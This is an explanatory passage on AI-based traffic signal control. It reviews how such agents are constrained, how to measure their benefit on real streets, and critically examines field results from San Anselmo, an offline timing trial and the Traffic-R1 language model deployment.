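When the agent takes over, engineers can limit what it controls. In Meess and colleagues' plan for Ingolstadt, the agent sets only the earliest and latest times at which each phase may end, within bounds taken from existing practice. The local controller still ends the phase when it detects a gap in traffic. Meess and colleagues argue that this keeps performance above a minimum even in traffic conditions the agent has never encountered.

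Measuring the benefit is harder on the street than in a simulator because traffic changes from week to week. Suppose waits fall by 30 per cent after a city installs an agent in June, but also fall by 10 per cent at a similar junction nearby where nothing changed. The agent then probably accounts for a fall of about 22 per cent (0.7/0.9 = 0.78), and the school holidays may account for the rest. A stronger design switches between the agent and the old controller on randomly chosen days, so that both run in a similar mix of weather, holidays and roadworks.

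### Field trials

A paper with "real-world" in its title may report simulation results rather than a field trial. *Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Signalized Traffic Corridor Control* (Shuvo, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2024) reports 4.9 to 19.9 per cent less delay than under actuated control in a simulation calibrated with data from Coral Gables, Florida.

Traffic signal controllers described as "AI" do not always learn from reward. One such controller has run the busiest junction in Marin County, in San Anselmo, California, since August 2025. According to US DOT's *A Real-Time AI-Assisted Traffic Signal Control System in San Anselmo, California* (2026), it simulates the next moments of traffic up to ten times a second and picks the best of the permitted timings. US DOT reports a reduction of about 30 per cent in time spent in traffic. Governing reports a similar figure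 for peak hours, which it attributes to an initial analysis by the vendor, Roundabout Technologies.

The town's public works director told Governing that the system saves over 90 hours a day across 65,000 vehicles, which works out at about 5 seconds per vehicle. That would be a 30 per cent saving only if drivers had previously spent an average of about 17 seconds at the junction, so the 30 per cent figure can hardly apply to the whole day. Particle.news' *San Anselmo Expands AI Traffic Signals Townwide After Early Gains* reports that a consultant will check the figures.

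*An Offline Meta Black-box Optimization Framework for Adaptive Design* (2024) describes a trial of computed timings at 26 real signals in an unnamed district. The researchers trained a model on four weeks of camera data, chose green times for each hour of a fifth week, and applied them. They compared the results with the week from the same month that had the most similar traffic. Traffic improved in most hours but not all. A matched week is a better comparison than an arbitrary earlier week, but it can still differ in ways the cameras do not record. The timings were fixed in advance for each hour, so the trial did not test an agent that responds to live traffic.

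The closest case to the agents in this literature is *Traffic-R1*, a small language model that chooses signal phases. Zou, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Traffic-R1*, trained it first to match traffic experts' decisions and then, in simulation, with a reward based on queue length and waiting time. It now controls ten junctions in an unnamed Chinese city. The developers themselves compared it with manual control over six weeks:

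| Measure | Manual control | Traffic-R1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average queue | 34.5 | 31.3 | −9.3% |
| Maximum queue | 50.3 | 48.1 | −4.4% |
| Operators' working hours | Over 2 | Over 0.5 | About −75% |

The paper's summary claims only that average queues fell by more than 5 per cent. Whether these differences are larger than chance would produce depends on how much queues vary from day to day. If the daily figures typically varied by 10 per cent and each method ran on 21 of the 42 days, a difference would need to exceed about 6 per cent to be distinguishable from chance. The change in the average queue would be large enough, but the change in the maximum would not.

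Queue length was also part of the model's reward, so the trial mainly confirms that the model does on the street what it learned in simulation. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that they could not collect drivers' responses systematically or run a longer evaluation. The comparison with manual control also does not show how the model would perform against well-tuned actuated signals, which need no operator.
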